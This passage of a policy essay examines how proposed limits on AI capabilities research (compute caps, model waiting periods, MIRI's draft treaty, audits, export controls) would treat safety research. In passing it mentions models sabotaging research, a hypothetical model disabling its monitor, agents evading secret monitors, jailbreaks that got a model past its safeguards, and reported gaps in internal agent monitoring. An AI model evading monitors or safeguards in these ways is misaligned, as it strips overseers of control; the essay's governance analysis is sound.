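A definition that counted everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield think a narrower one may still be worthwhile, because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety. They also want outsiders to keep their access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their definition therefore excludes "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", among other things. Safety work is excluded only if it is narrow, so a project labeled as safety can still count as a capabilities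 activity.

The 2026 proposals accept that the definition won't match the real effect of every project. They strongly favor mistakenly restricting harmless work over mistakenly exempting work that speeds up AI. The 1985 directive on fundamental research had the opposite default, since it left results unrestricted unless the government had a reason to classify them.

This preference is easier to defend for a compute cap than for a ban. Suppose a company may spend 15% of its compute on capabilities activities, and a reviewer wrongly counts a study of deception that needs 0.5% toward that limit. The study can still go ahead, but it uses up a thirtieth of the allowance. Managers rationing the allowance might choose experiments that improve the product instead. Under a waiting period, the same mistake would keep the team from using the new model until the period ended.

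If the definition proves hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest that regulators could stop exempting narrow safety activities, narrow product development, or both. Without its exemption, safety research would compete with capabilities research for the same capped compute. A company that disputed many classifications could therefore cause its own safety teams to lose their exemption, but that might not deter a company that placed little value on safety research.

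Westover and Sheffield also think it hardly matters how the definition treats work that uses very little compute. The history of the field gives some reason to doubt this. Fu and colleagues developed H3 with models of about 125 million weights, which are tiny by current standards. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute behind 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow such innovation much, but also found that among the improvements that took significant resources, the requirements doubled every year. Discoveries that need little compute may therefore become a smaller part of progress.

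A project that needs a ten-thousandth of a company's compute fits under almost any cap, however a reviewer classifies it, so a better definition would not solve this problem. If ideas that need little compute turn out to matter a great deal, the weakness is the choice to limit compute.

### Any positive effect on capabilities

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on the same day as Westover and Sheffield's proposal, classifies compute by the effect of the work. Compute counts as capabilities compute if the work has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also makes models safer. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. When a company trains on its customers' conversations, the compute that produced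 those conversations counts too.

Companies would publish how they divide their compute and then move much of it away from capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the blog version of the proposal, illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer conversations used in training | 66% | 20% |
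| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Safety research with little effect on capabilities belongs under "other research", which nearly triples. But much of what companies call safety research would not qualify, because anything that advances both safety and capabilities goes under the cap. Learning from human preferences would count as capabilities research because it made models far more useful, and so would the repair to the coding agent.

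Dean and Larsen are less strict in other parts of the proposal. They describe exempt research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, and exempt internal use of models as having no "significant" effects on them. They admit that a crisp definition is hard, and think the exact wording matters little as long as nobody can use exempt compute to produce large capability gains.

Most interpretability research would be exempt under a rule that allows a "minimal" positive effect on capabilities, but it might count as capabilities work under a rule that excludes "any" such effect, because it could someday help someone build a better model. The study of induction heads had a positive effect because it led to H3, though a reviewer could reasonably call that effect minimal. When the study began, the reviewer would have had to guess what its effect would be.

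### Publication instead of a safety test

The AI Futures Project, where Larsen, Dean and Lifland work, had earlier suggested a way to avoid judging effects. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published four options, which they called tentative, in *How to pace the US frontier* on 5 August, about a week after the employees' letter.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to spend all of their compute on serving customers. Taken literally, this rule would leave none for their own safety experiments, although Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap.

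Another option would require a company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company published all the code and outputs from the 25%, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide whether the work was really about safety.

This resembles the fundamental research exclusion, but Lifland and colleagues use publication as a deterrent. A company that uses its safety allowance to develop a cheaper training method would have to share the method with its competitors. Outsiders would also notice egregious violations.

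Mandatory publication works best as a deterrent against a company that wants an advantage over its rivals. It does less to stop a discovery from speeding up the whole industry. A company might even publish such a discovery willingly if it expected its competitors to publish useful ones in return. Lifland and colleagues also argue that slowing American companies would slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal. If a safety project accidentally produced a better algorithm, mandatory publication would let Chinese companies use it without having to steal it.

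The limited exceptions would have to cover safety work that must stay secret, such as the deception detector, and a reviewer would have to judge whether a secret project was really safety research. Reviewers would probably make fewer of these judgements than under Dean and Larsen's rule, but outsiders could not inspect the projects being judged.

### Rules on which model may be used

A third option from Lifland and colleagues would let companies use a model for AI research and development only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This is much longer than Amodei's 60 to 90 days. The delay would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next, and postpone the day when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor.

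Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, discusses a similar rule, which he calls an internal deployment lag. Under this rule, a company may not use a new model internally until a waiting period has passed. Auditors would enforce it by making sure that no work inside the company ran on the restricted model. The rule has no exemption for safety research. If safety teams could use the model, auditors would have to find out what people were doing with it as well as whether it was running.

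Companies could also get around the rule by having capabilities researchers use the version of the new model that customers can already buy, or a competitor's model. Lifland notes that enforcement would have to cover both. A legal definition of "internal use" would therefore need to include work done with either, not just with the company's own copy of the model.

Under a rule about models, unlike a compute cap, it matters whether researchers are studying a new model or using it as an assistant. A team that tests a new model for deception has to run that model, but it can use an older one to write the test software and sort the results. An exemption for studying the newest model would be much narrower than one for all safety research. It would protect work that nobody can do with an older model, without letting a safety team use the newest assistant to build tools that the capabilities team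 might borrow. Some studies would still need the new model as both subject and assistant, such as those that ask a model to explain its own internal activity.

Lifland argues instead for a compute cap, with 10% as an example, because he wants regulators to slow software improvements and not only delay training runs. If researchers keep finding better algorithms while a training run waits for approval, progress may jump when the run starts. A cap slows the experiments that produce those algorithms.

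A cap requires someone to classify all of a company's research, including experiments that involve no new model. A rule about the newest model requires classifying only the work that uses it, so a model rule with an exemption is easier to administer. However, it leaves researchers free to make as much progress as they can with older models.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes that policymakers list the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks, instead of the kinds that are exempt, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources elsewhere. Safety researchers would need no exemption unless their work was on the list. But a new kind of capabilities research would also remain unrestricted until someone added it, which is the error Westover and Sheffield most want to avoid.

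### MIRI's draft agreement

In late 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to build superintelligence, had drafted a much stricter boundary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades.

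The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which is about four times the ceiling.

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, though they call this "normally a bad idea". Their main reason is that better algorithms would undermine the limits on training. They estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After n years, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take

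10^24 / 3^n

operations. This falls below 10^22 when 3^n exceeds 100, or after a little more than four years. A run as capable as the largest legal one today would then need no approval or monitoring. Progress could also come suddenly. The transformer design reduced the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress, and a different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than current methods do.

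The restrictions would cover research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second category could include a project that makes no model more capable. For example, one way to stop people from training models on a set of chips is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training requires the chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. A method for training over slow cables would defeat that check, even if the researchers wanted it only for cheaper safety experiments.

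The explicit exceptions that Scher and colleagues describe are for products that use AI safely in particular applications, such as self-driving cars. Alignment research doesn't fit easily into this category, since it concerns the general models that the agreement is meant to hold back. But they clearly want it to continue, since one possible condition they give for lifting the restrictions is that the alignment field has a years-long record of solving the problems it takes on.

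The proposed limits would still allow much safety research. People could still run existing models, including to test them for deception or study their internal activity. Trying a new way to train a model to be honest would be harder. Inspectors would check that training runs between the two thresholds used only approved methods, perhaps from a list, and would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research. A team with a new honesty method would therefore need approval before testing it at that scale.

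Scher and colleagues disagree with Amodei most sharply about using new models to do safety research, which his waiting period would allow. They doubt that the first models able to automate alignment research could solve its hardest problems quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. The models might also be misaligned, and researchers would then need a way to get useful work from them anyway. Scher and colleagues accept that such a plan might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

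They also wanted to stop before AI could do much of the work of building new AI. They wrote that past that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Models already do much of the work of building new AI, so a similar agreement today would probably need rules on use from the start.

### Five projects under four tests

These proposals mix several tests. To see where the tests give different results, suppose an AI company has just trained a new model and wants to begin five projects.

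- **Jailbreak test:** Software writes thousands of prompts to get past the new model's safeguards. The company will keep the successful ones secret. The test needs little compute.
- **Feature study:** An interpretability team looks for patterns of internal activity that appear when the model misleads someone. The team will publish its results and needs little compute.
- **Reward model:** Engineers build a better model for scoring answers, with the stated aim of making the company's chatbot more honest. They will keep the details confidential and need several large training runs.
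- **Monitor:** A separate model reads every action that the company's coding agents take and flags suspicious ones. The company will keep its design secret so that nobody can train an agent to evade it. The monitor runs all day and uses a lot of compute.
- **Training method:** Engineers develop a way to stop long training runs from failing partway through. They want to save money. They plan to publish, and they need only small models for their experiments.

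An openness test exempts a project if the company will publish it. A test of stated purpose exempts a project that researchers describe as safety work. An effect test exempts a project that reviewers do not expect to make AI more capable or cheaper to develop. A resources test might, for example, exempt any project that uses less than a thousandth of the company's compute.

| Project | Openness | Stated purpose | Expected effect | Resources |
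|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak test | Restricted | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Feature study | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on the wording | Exempt |
| Reward model | Restricted | Exempt | Restricted | Restricted |
| Monitor | Restricted | Exempt | Exempt | Restricted |
| Training method | Exempt | Restricted | Restricted | Exempt |

The openness test does worst at slowing capabilities research while sparing other research. It restricts the jailbreak test and the monitor, both of which ought to stay secret, and exempts a training method that any company could then copy. The resources test also exempts the training method, and it restricts the monitor because watching every agent is expensive.

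The stated-purpose test gives a clearly wrong result only once in the table, where it exempts the reward model. But the engineers working on the training method could truthfully add to their plan that failed training runs also ruin safety experiments, and they might then qualify too. The test works only as long as people describe their aims without thinking about the exemption.

The effect test is the hardest of the four to pass by rewording a project's description, but it requires reviewers to predict the project's effects. Before-and-after capability tests would help them assess the reward model. Those tests would miss the benefit of the training method, which is a cheaper training run, so reviewers would have to measure cost. No quick measurement would determine how to classify the feature study.

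Even the monitor is not an entirely clear case. If it works well, managers may trust the coding agents with more of the company's research, which would speed up AI development. A strict reading of "any positive capabilities effects" could count that against the monitor. A reviewer who read the rule that way would discourage companies from monitoring the agents they already use.

### What each mistake costs

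| Project | If wrongly restricted | If wrongly exempted |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak test | Criminals may find the weakness first | Successful attacks could become training data |
| Feature study | Researchers may notice deception late | Occasionally, a better design for future models |
| Reward model | The chatbot stays less honest for longer | A more capable model, perhaps within days |
| Monitor | Agents work with less supervision | Managers may give agents more research to do |
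| Training method | Some wasted compute | Cheaper training runs across the industry |

The consequences of a wrong decision differ so much between projects that a single preference for restricting or exempting doubtful work will suit some projects badly. Westover and Sheffield's preference for restriction makes sense for the training method. If a reviewer wrongly restricts the method, the company wastes some compute, but nobody can take the method back once it is published. Their preference makes much less sense for the jailbreak test, where restriction gains little and a delay could leave users exposed. If a rule restricted research but not sales, a company could sell a model that it was not allowed to test.

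An economic model supports giving more weight to mistakes that hold back safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, but may not take too much compute from customers or delay any capability for too long. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

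Those figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. The model also limits delays, which restricts how much good a cut in capabilities research could do in it. Westover and Sheffield could rightly object that their cap is meant for a situation where longer delays are acceptable. Still, if extra safety compute is anywhere near as valuable as Gan assumes, a definition that wrongly puts much of it under a cap could do serious harm.

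Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the share for safety research before anyone knows how well that research will work, "unless safety work also advances capability". This exception matters for projects like the reward model. If such a project counts towards the safety share, the company can meet its obligation while improving its main product, and may leave out projects with no commercial use.

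## Who would decide what is exempt, and how would it be checked?

The researchers on a project usually know best whether it could make AI models more capable, but their company gains if the project counts as safety research. A limit on capabilities research could still let companies classify their own projects. It could instead rely on licensed auditors who examine a company's records afterwards, evaluators who work inside the company, or an agency that rules on projects before they begin. Export control has long combined self-classification with agency rulings.

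### Rulings on doubtful exports

Most exporters classify their own products. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, an engineer or lawyer at the company compares an item with the entries on the Commerce Control List, decides whether it needs a licence and keeps the records for five years. The company does not need the Bureau of Industry and Security to approve this decision, though the bureau may investigate later.

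An exporter in doubt can ask BIS for a formal classification, which the agency is supposed to provide within 14 days. The exporter can also request an advisory opinion about a particular transaction, due within 30 days, but a favourable opinion does not oblige BIS to grant a licence later. If it is unclear whether an item falls under the civilian or the arms rules, the State Department decides, and an applicant who has no answer after 45 days may ask it to speed up. Difficult cases can take far longer; Bernstein waited three years for an answer about his encryption paper.

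A wilful violation of the civilian rules carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without proving that the exporter knew about the violation. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $375,000 (in 2025), whichever is larger. Exporters who report their own violations can expect a lower penalty.

These penalties would suit AI research badly. An experiment inside a company has no sale price to double, and $375,000 is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. The threat of prison would worry an individual engineer much more, so a law that copied both penalties might frighten careful researchers while barely affecting a company that wanted to cheat.

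An agency ruling on AI projects would also have a harder job than BIS, because it would have to predict the effects of research, while much of the Commerce Control List covers things people can measure. Lifland and colleagues warn that rules based on subjective risk assessments are "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence", and the same is true of rules based on predictions about research.

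Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, shows how much power one office can acquire. It sets up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider is assigned to catch errors. It proposes that research centres working under contract to the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before agencies make the final decision. These centres already have the staff and secure buildings, but adding them to the process would still take time.

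### From job logs to a published share

An audit after the event requires good records. Dean and Larsen propose a four-step system for producing them, called verified compute allocation disclosure.

The company first logs every job on its chips and measures its size in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. When employees use a model as an assistant, the log records which model they used, how much text was processed, and usually the conversation. If an AI agent launches a training run, the log links the run to the agent. An auditor could therefore start from a supposed safety project and trace the other jobs it launched.

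The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. AI software and people sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare machines and new ones not yet in use.

In the third step, the company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 exempt research projects chosen at random in proportion to compute, so a project that uses twice as much is twice as likely to appear. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish all this through a channel with penalties for false statements, such as their financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully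 if they could be liable for them.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. According to Lifland, the auditor must confirm that the company used its visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute elsewhere. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that cloud providers could probably detect customers who split or modify jobs to avoid regulation. This helps less when a company owns its data centres, because no outside provider monitors its jobs. A company's own oversight may also be incomplete. In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents had gaps.

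### How relabelling would change the totals

In Dean and Larsen's example, an imaginary company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 4% on other research. Suppose its managers relabel four percentage points of capabilities research as safety research. The reported capabilities share falls to 60%, which looks like a small slowdown even though the work hasn't changed, and the share for other research doubles to 8%. Someone who looked only at the capabilities figure might not notice the relabeling, but an auditor would want to know why exempt research had doubled.

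The same four percentage points matter more under a tight limit. If the company had to keep capabilities research to 15% of its compute, relabelling four points' worth as exempt would let it use 19%, over a quarter more than the limit. Exempt research would also be larger by then, so an extra four points would stand out less.

Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be below 16%, which few people would worry about.

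The random sample is good at catching large-scale relabelling. If a fraction f of the exempt research compute is mislabelled, the chance that at least one of 30 independent draws finds a mislabelled project is

1 − (1 − f)^30

In the example above, half of the exempt research is mislabelled, so the sample is practically certain to include some mislabelled work. The chance falls to 79% if only 5% is mislabelled, and to 26% if 1% is. Repeating the draw every two weeks raises these chances.

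Small projects would usually be missed. A project that used a ten-thousandth of the exempt compute would appear in about 0.3% of disclosures, and the experiments behind a new design like H3 can be that small. Even if a project is drawn, reviewers may misjudge it because the company writes the description. A reward model "for honesty" may sound like safety research until someone tests the chatbot's other abilities.

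Stricter counting could lead a company to run fewer safety tests, for example if each one required a week of paperwork. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), a paper on counting the resources used to develop a model, warns against standards that discourage responsible risk management.

### Anthropic's figures for its own compute

Anthropic published an early version of such a disclosure in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research the company's models do, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

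About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. For the research and development done by AI, the safety share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for software that checks for misuse. It also says that safety research generally needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share understates the effort.

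Dean and Larsen also recommend leaving out mixed work, and the result for their imaginary company is almost the same, with exempt research getting 4 of the 68 points it spends on research. But Anthropic's figures cover a single week, and a large training run could make any one week unusual. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and accepts that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks.

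The same publication suggests how much material an auditor would have to sort. To measure how much research its models do, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader judged how much of the work AI did. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. An auditor checking every research job would also depend on AI to do most of the reading. If the AI belonged to the company being audited, the auditor would need to recheck a sample by hand or with someone else's model.

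### Evaluators with an employee's access

Embedded evaluators could see much that logs don't record. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which lets evaluators watch models being trained, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to employees. They could find out when a model finished training, which starts the 14-day wait, and ask an engineer what a project was for.

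Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the point applies directly to a waiting period, because any breach would happen inside the company, possibly months before the public heard of the model.

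In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to its internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to having bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

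METR published its first results under this arrangement on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review shows that the access is real, since METR used Anthropic's private data to publicly question how the company applied its own rule.

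Readers could not check much of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other AI developers move faster. This makes sense if the aim is to slow AI development, but withholding such evidence would make it hard to build a shared understanding of what counts as safety research. BIS removes companies' details from the advisory opinions it posts, and other exporters can still learn from them. That may not work as well for rulings on AI training methods, because the confidential detail may be the reason for the decision.

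Funding for evaluators is another problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need independence and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake may hesitate to rule against its client on a doubtful project. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

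### Approval before the work or an audit after it

If a safety team needed prior approval and applied on the day a model finished training, the export deadlines would leave it this much of the waiting period:

| Time to a ruling | Anthropic's 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (formal classification) | 0 days | 46 days | 76 days |
| 30 days (advisory opinion) | 0 days | 30 days | 60 days |
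| 45 days (before asking the State Department to hurry) | 0 days | 15 days | 45 days |

A team could avoid much of this delay by applying while the model is still in training for work it already knows it will want to do, such as testing for deception or looking for ways around the safeguards. But it cannot apply in advance to study a problem nobody has seen yet. If the new model starts disabling its monitor on the third day, for example, the team needs to investigate that afternoon.

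Auditing the work later lets the team start at once, but a company can misuse that freedom for a while before anyone notices. If reports were due every two weeks, engineers could spend that long on a better training method before the first report, and the auditor would then need time to question the figures. A regulator could deduct the compute from the company's next allowance or lengthen its next wait, but the engineers would still know the method.

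Prior approval is easier to justify for projects that train or change a model than for those that only test or monitor one. Catching a wrongful exemption a month late matters little for a jailbreak test, but a company that wrongly exempted a reward model may by then be using a model improved with it to write its training code.

Embedded evaluators could reduce the delay on both sides, because an engineer unsure whether a project was exempt could ask one of them the same day. Six METR employees could not review everything at a company whose agents made more than a billion decisions in August, but they might be able to review the few large projects that people disagreed about. If they approved projects in advance, another organisation would have to do the later audit so that they were not checking their own decisions.

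## Would researchers outside the large companies be spared?

An exemption permits researchers outside AI companies to study a new model, but they still need someone to give them access to it. Anthropic's safety staff can start studying a new model on the day its training ends, but a professor usually cannot, because the company has not released the model yet and the 14-day wait does not require it to give anyone access.

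The access outside researchers need depends on their work. Anyone with an account can test how a released model behaves. To study its internal activity, researchers need either the model's weights or a company willing to run the experiment on its own computers. Researchers looking for ways around a model's safeguards need the company to tolerate prompts that look like an attack.

### Research exemptions in current AI law

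Article 2 of the EU's AI Act has two exclusions for research. One covers models and systems developed and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. Both apply equally to safety and capabilities research. A university that trains a small model to study deception can rely on the first. A company experimenting on its next product can rely on the second, but neither exclusion gives the university access to the company's model.

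In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a control on model weights. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence for the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS excluded all published weights, however capable the model, and unpublished models weaker than the best published one. The control would therefore have covered fewer models whenever someone published a stronger one.

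None of the exceptions Gibson Dunn lists was for safety research. Access depended on where an organisation, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters. A British or Japanese laboratory could have received closed weights fairly easily, while a Chinese one could not have at all. Most other countries, including Israel and Singapore, were in between.

The control never took practical effect. In May 2025, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to formally withdraw and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

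China's October 2026 draft list of controlled AI technologies exempts technology that papers or open-source releases have already made public. The American fundamental research exclusion applies earlier, once researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. If the draft becomes law, a Chinese safety team might need a licence to show foreign colleagues an unpublished result that an American university could share without one.

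### The ban on foreign users in June 2026

A year after dropping the weights rule, the US government restricted two models by private letter. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

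The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. But the order took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off every customer, including American professors, even though the rule was about foreigners.

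The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never for a ban this broad. Anthropic's description of the order mentions no exception for research. The fundamental research exclusion would have helped little anyway, since it covers only the results of research.

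Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. Cyber Security News (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's letter, under which exports no longer need a licence, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", wording that covers the company's foreign staff. The ban had lasted 18 days for foreign safety researchers at Anthropic, longer than the waiting period from which safety work is now exempt.

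*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that vetting people according to risk would let American AI companies keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. The 2007 advisory committee on deemed exports proposed something similar. A vetting scheme could also cover US citizens, whom a nationality rule misses.

Vetting has drawbacks too. If the vetters treat Chinese birth as a warning sign, the fear that surveys found among scientists of Chinese origin could spread to AI companies. Vetting also takes time, so a company would have to finish it before a new model existed. It works much better for employees than for outsiders, because a company can investigate a few thousand staff but not the hundreds of millions of people who use its products. A doctoral student in Toronto, for example, has no employer in the scheme to vouch for her.

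### Britain's AI Security Institute

Foreign government testers have had trouble as well. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release since 2023, but only with the companies' agreement. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and to secure American systems before partners received the models.

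Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. A few months earlier, the institute had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, alongside US agencies and private groups.

The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). But the reversal gave Britain no new right to the models. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the things that the unpublished American testing framework might forbid.

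An exemption for safety research in Amodei's proposed law would allow the institute's work during a waiting period, but the White House could still ask the company not to hand over the model.

### The unpublished testing framework

That framework came out of Executive Order 14409, which also set up the classified test of hacking abilities. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a company can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with "trusted partners", who usually get it before the public. Taking part is voluntary, and the order bars officials from turning the process into a licence requirement.

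The White House finalised the details of its AI model evaluation framework in August and kept them secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the preview largely left out open-source developers. In September the group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records through a request and a lawsuit, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

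For researchers, the most important unknown is who can be a trusted partner. In June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers at the government's request. Its executives told WIRED that they had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback, but said they could not explain how officials decided (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). In July, The Next Web cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partners in their restricted security programmes (*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary.

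The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Congress should require disclosure and let companies go to court. The think tank is a determined critic of President Trump but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its complaint about secrecy is even stronger for a university than for a company. OpenAI at least knows that officials are reviewing its list, while a university missing from that list cannot tell whether the company or the government left it off, or what it would have to change to be included.

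The government has a fair reason to go first, because a model that finds software flaws quickly could help attackers exploit them before anyone repairs them. It may also have reason to hide the tests, since a company could train a model to pass tests it had seen. Neither reason applies to the conditions for a university to become a partner, which officials could publish without revealing any test questions.

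The order of access also matters for a waiting period. Suppose a company gives the government a new model on the day training ends, and officials take the full 30 days. A university on the partner list would then receive the model 16 days after Anthropic's 14-day wait had ended. Under a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, the university would have 30 to 60 days left if officials finished on time. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) doubts that they always would, partly because one of the agencies responsible has lost a third of its staff.

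Researchers without access to a model could still learn from official test results. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports doubts about whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US counterpart of the British institute, can keep sharing its findings publicly.

Published models are the main exception. The framework takes a hands-off approach to them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so a university can download an advanced Chinese model such as Qwen and study it without asking permission.

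### Filters and safe harbours

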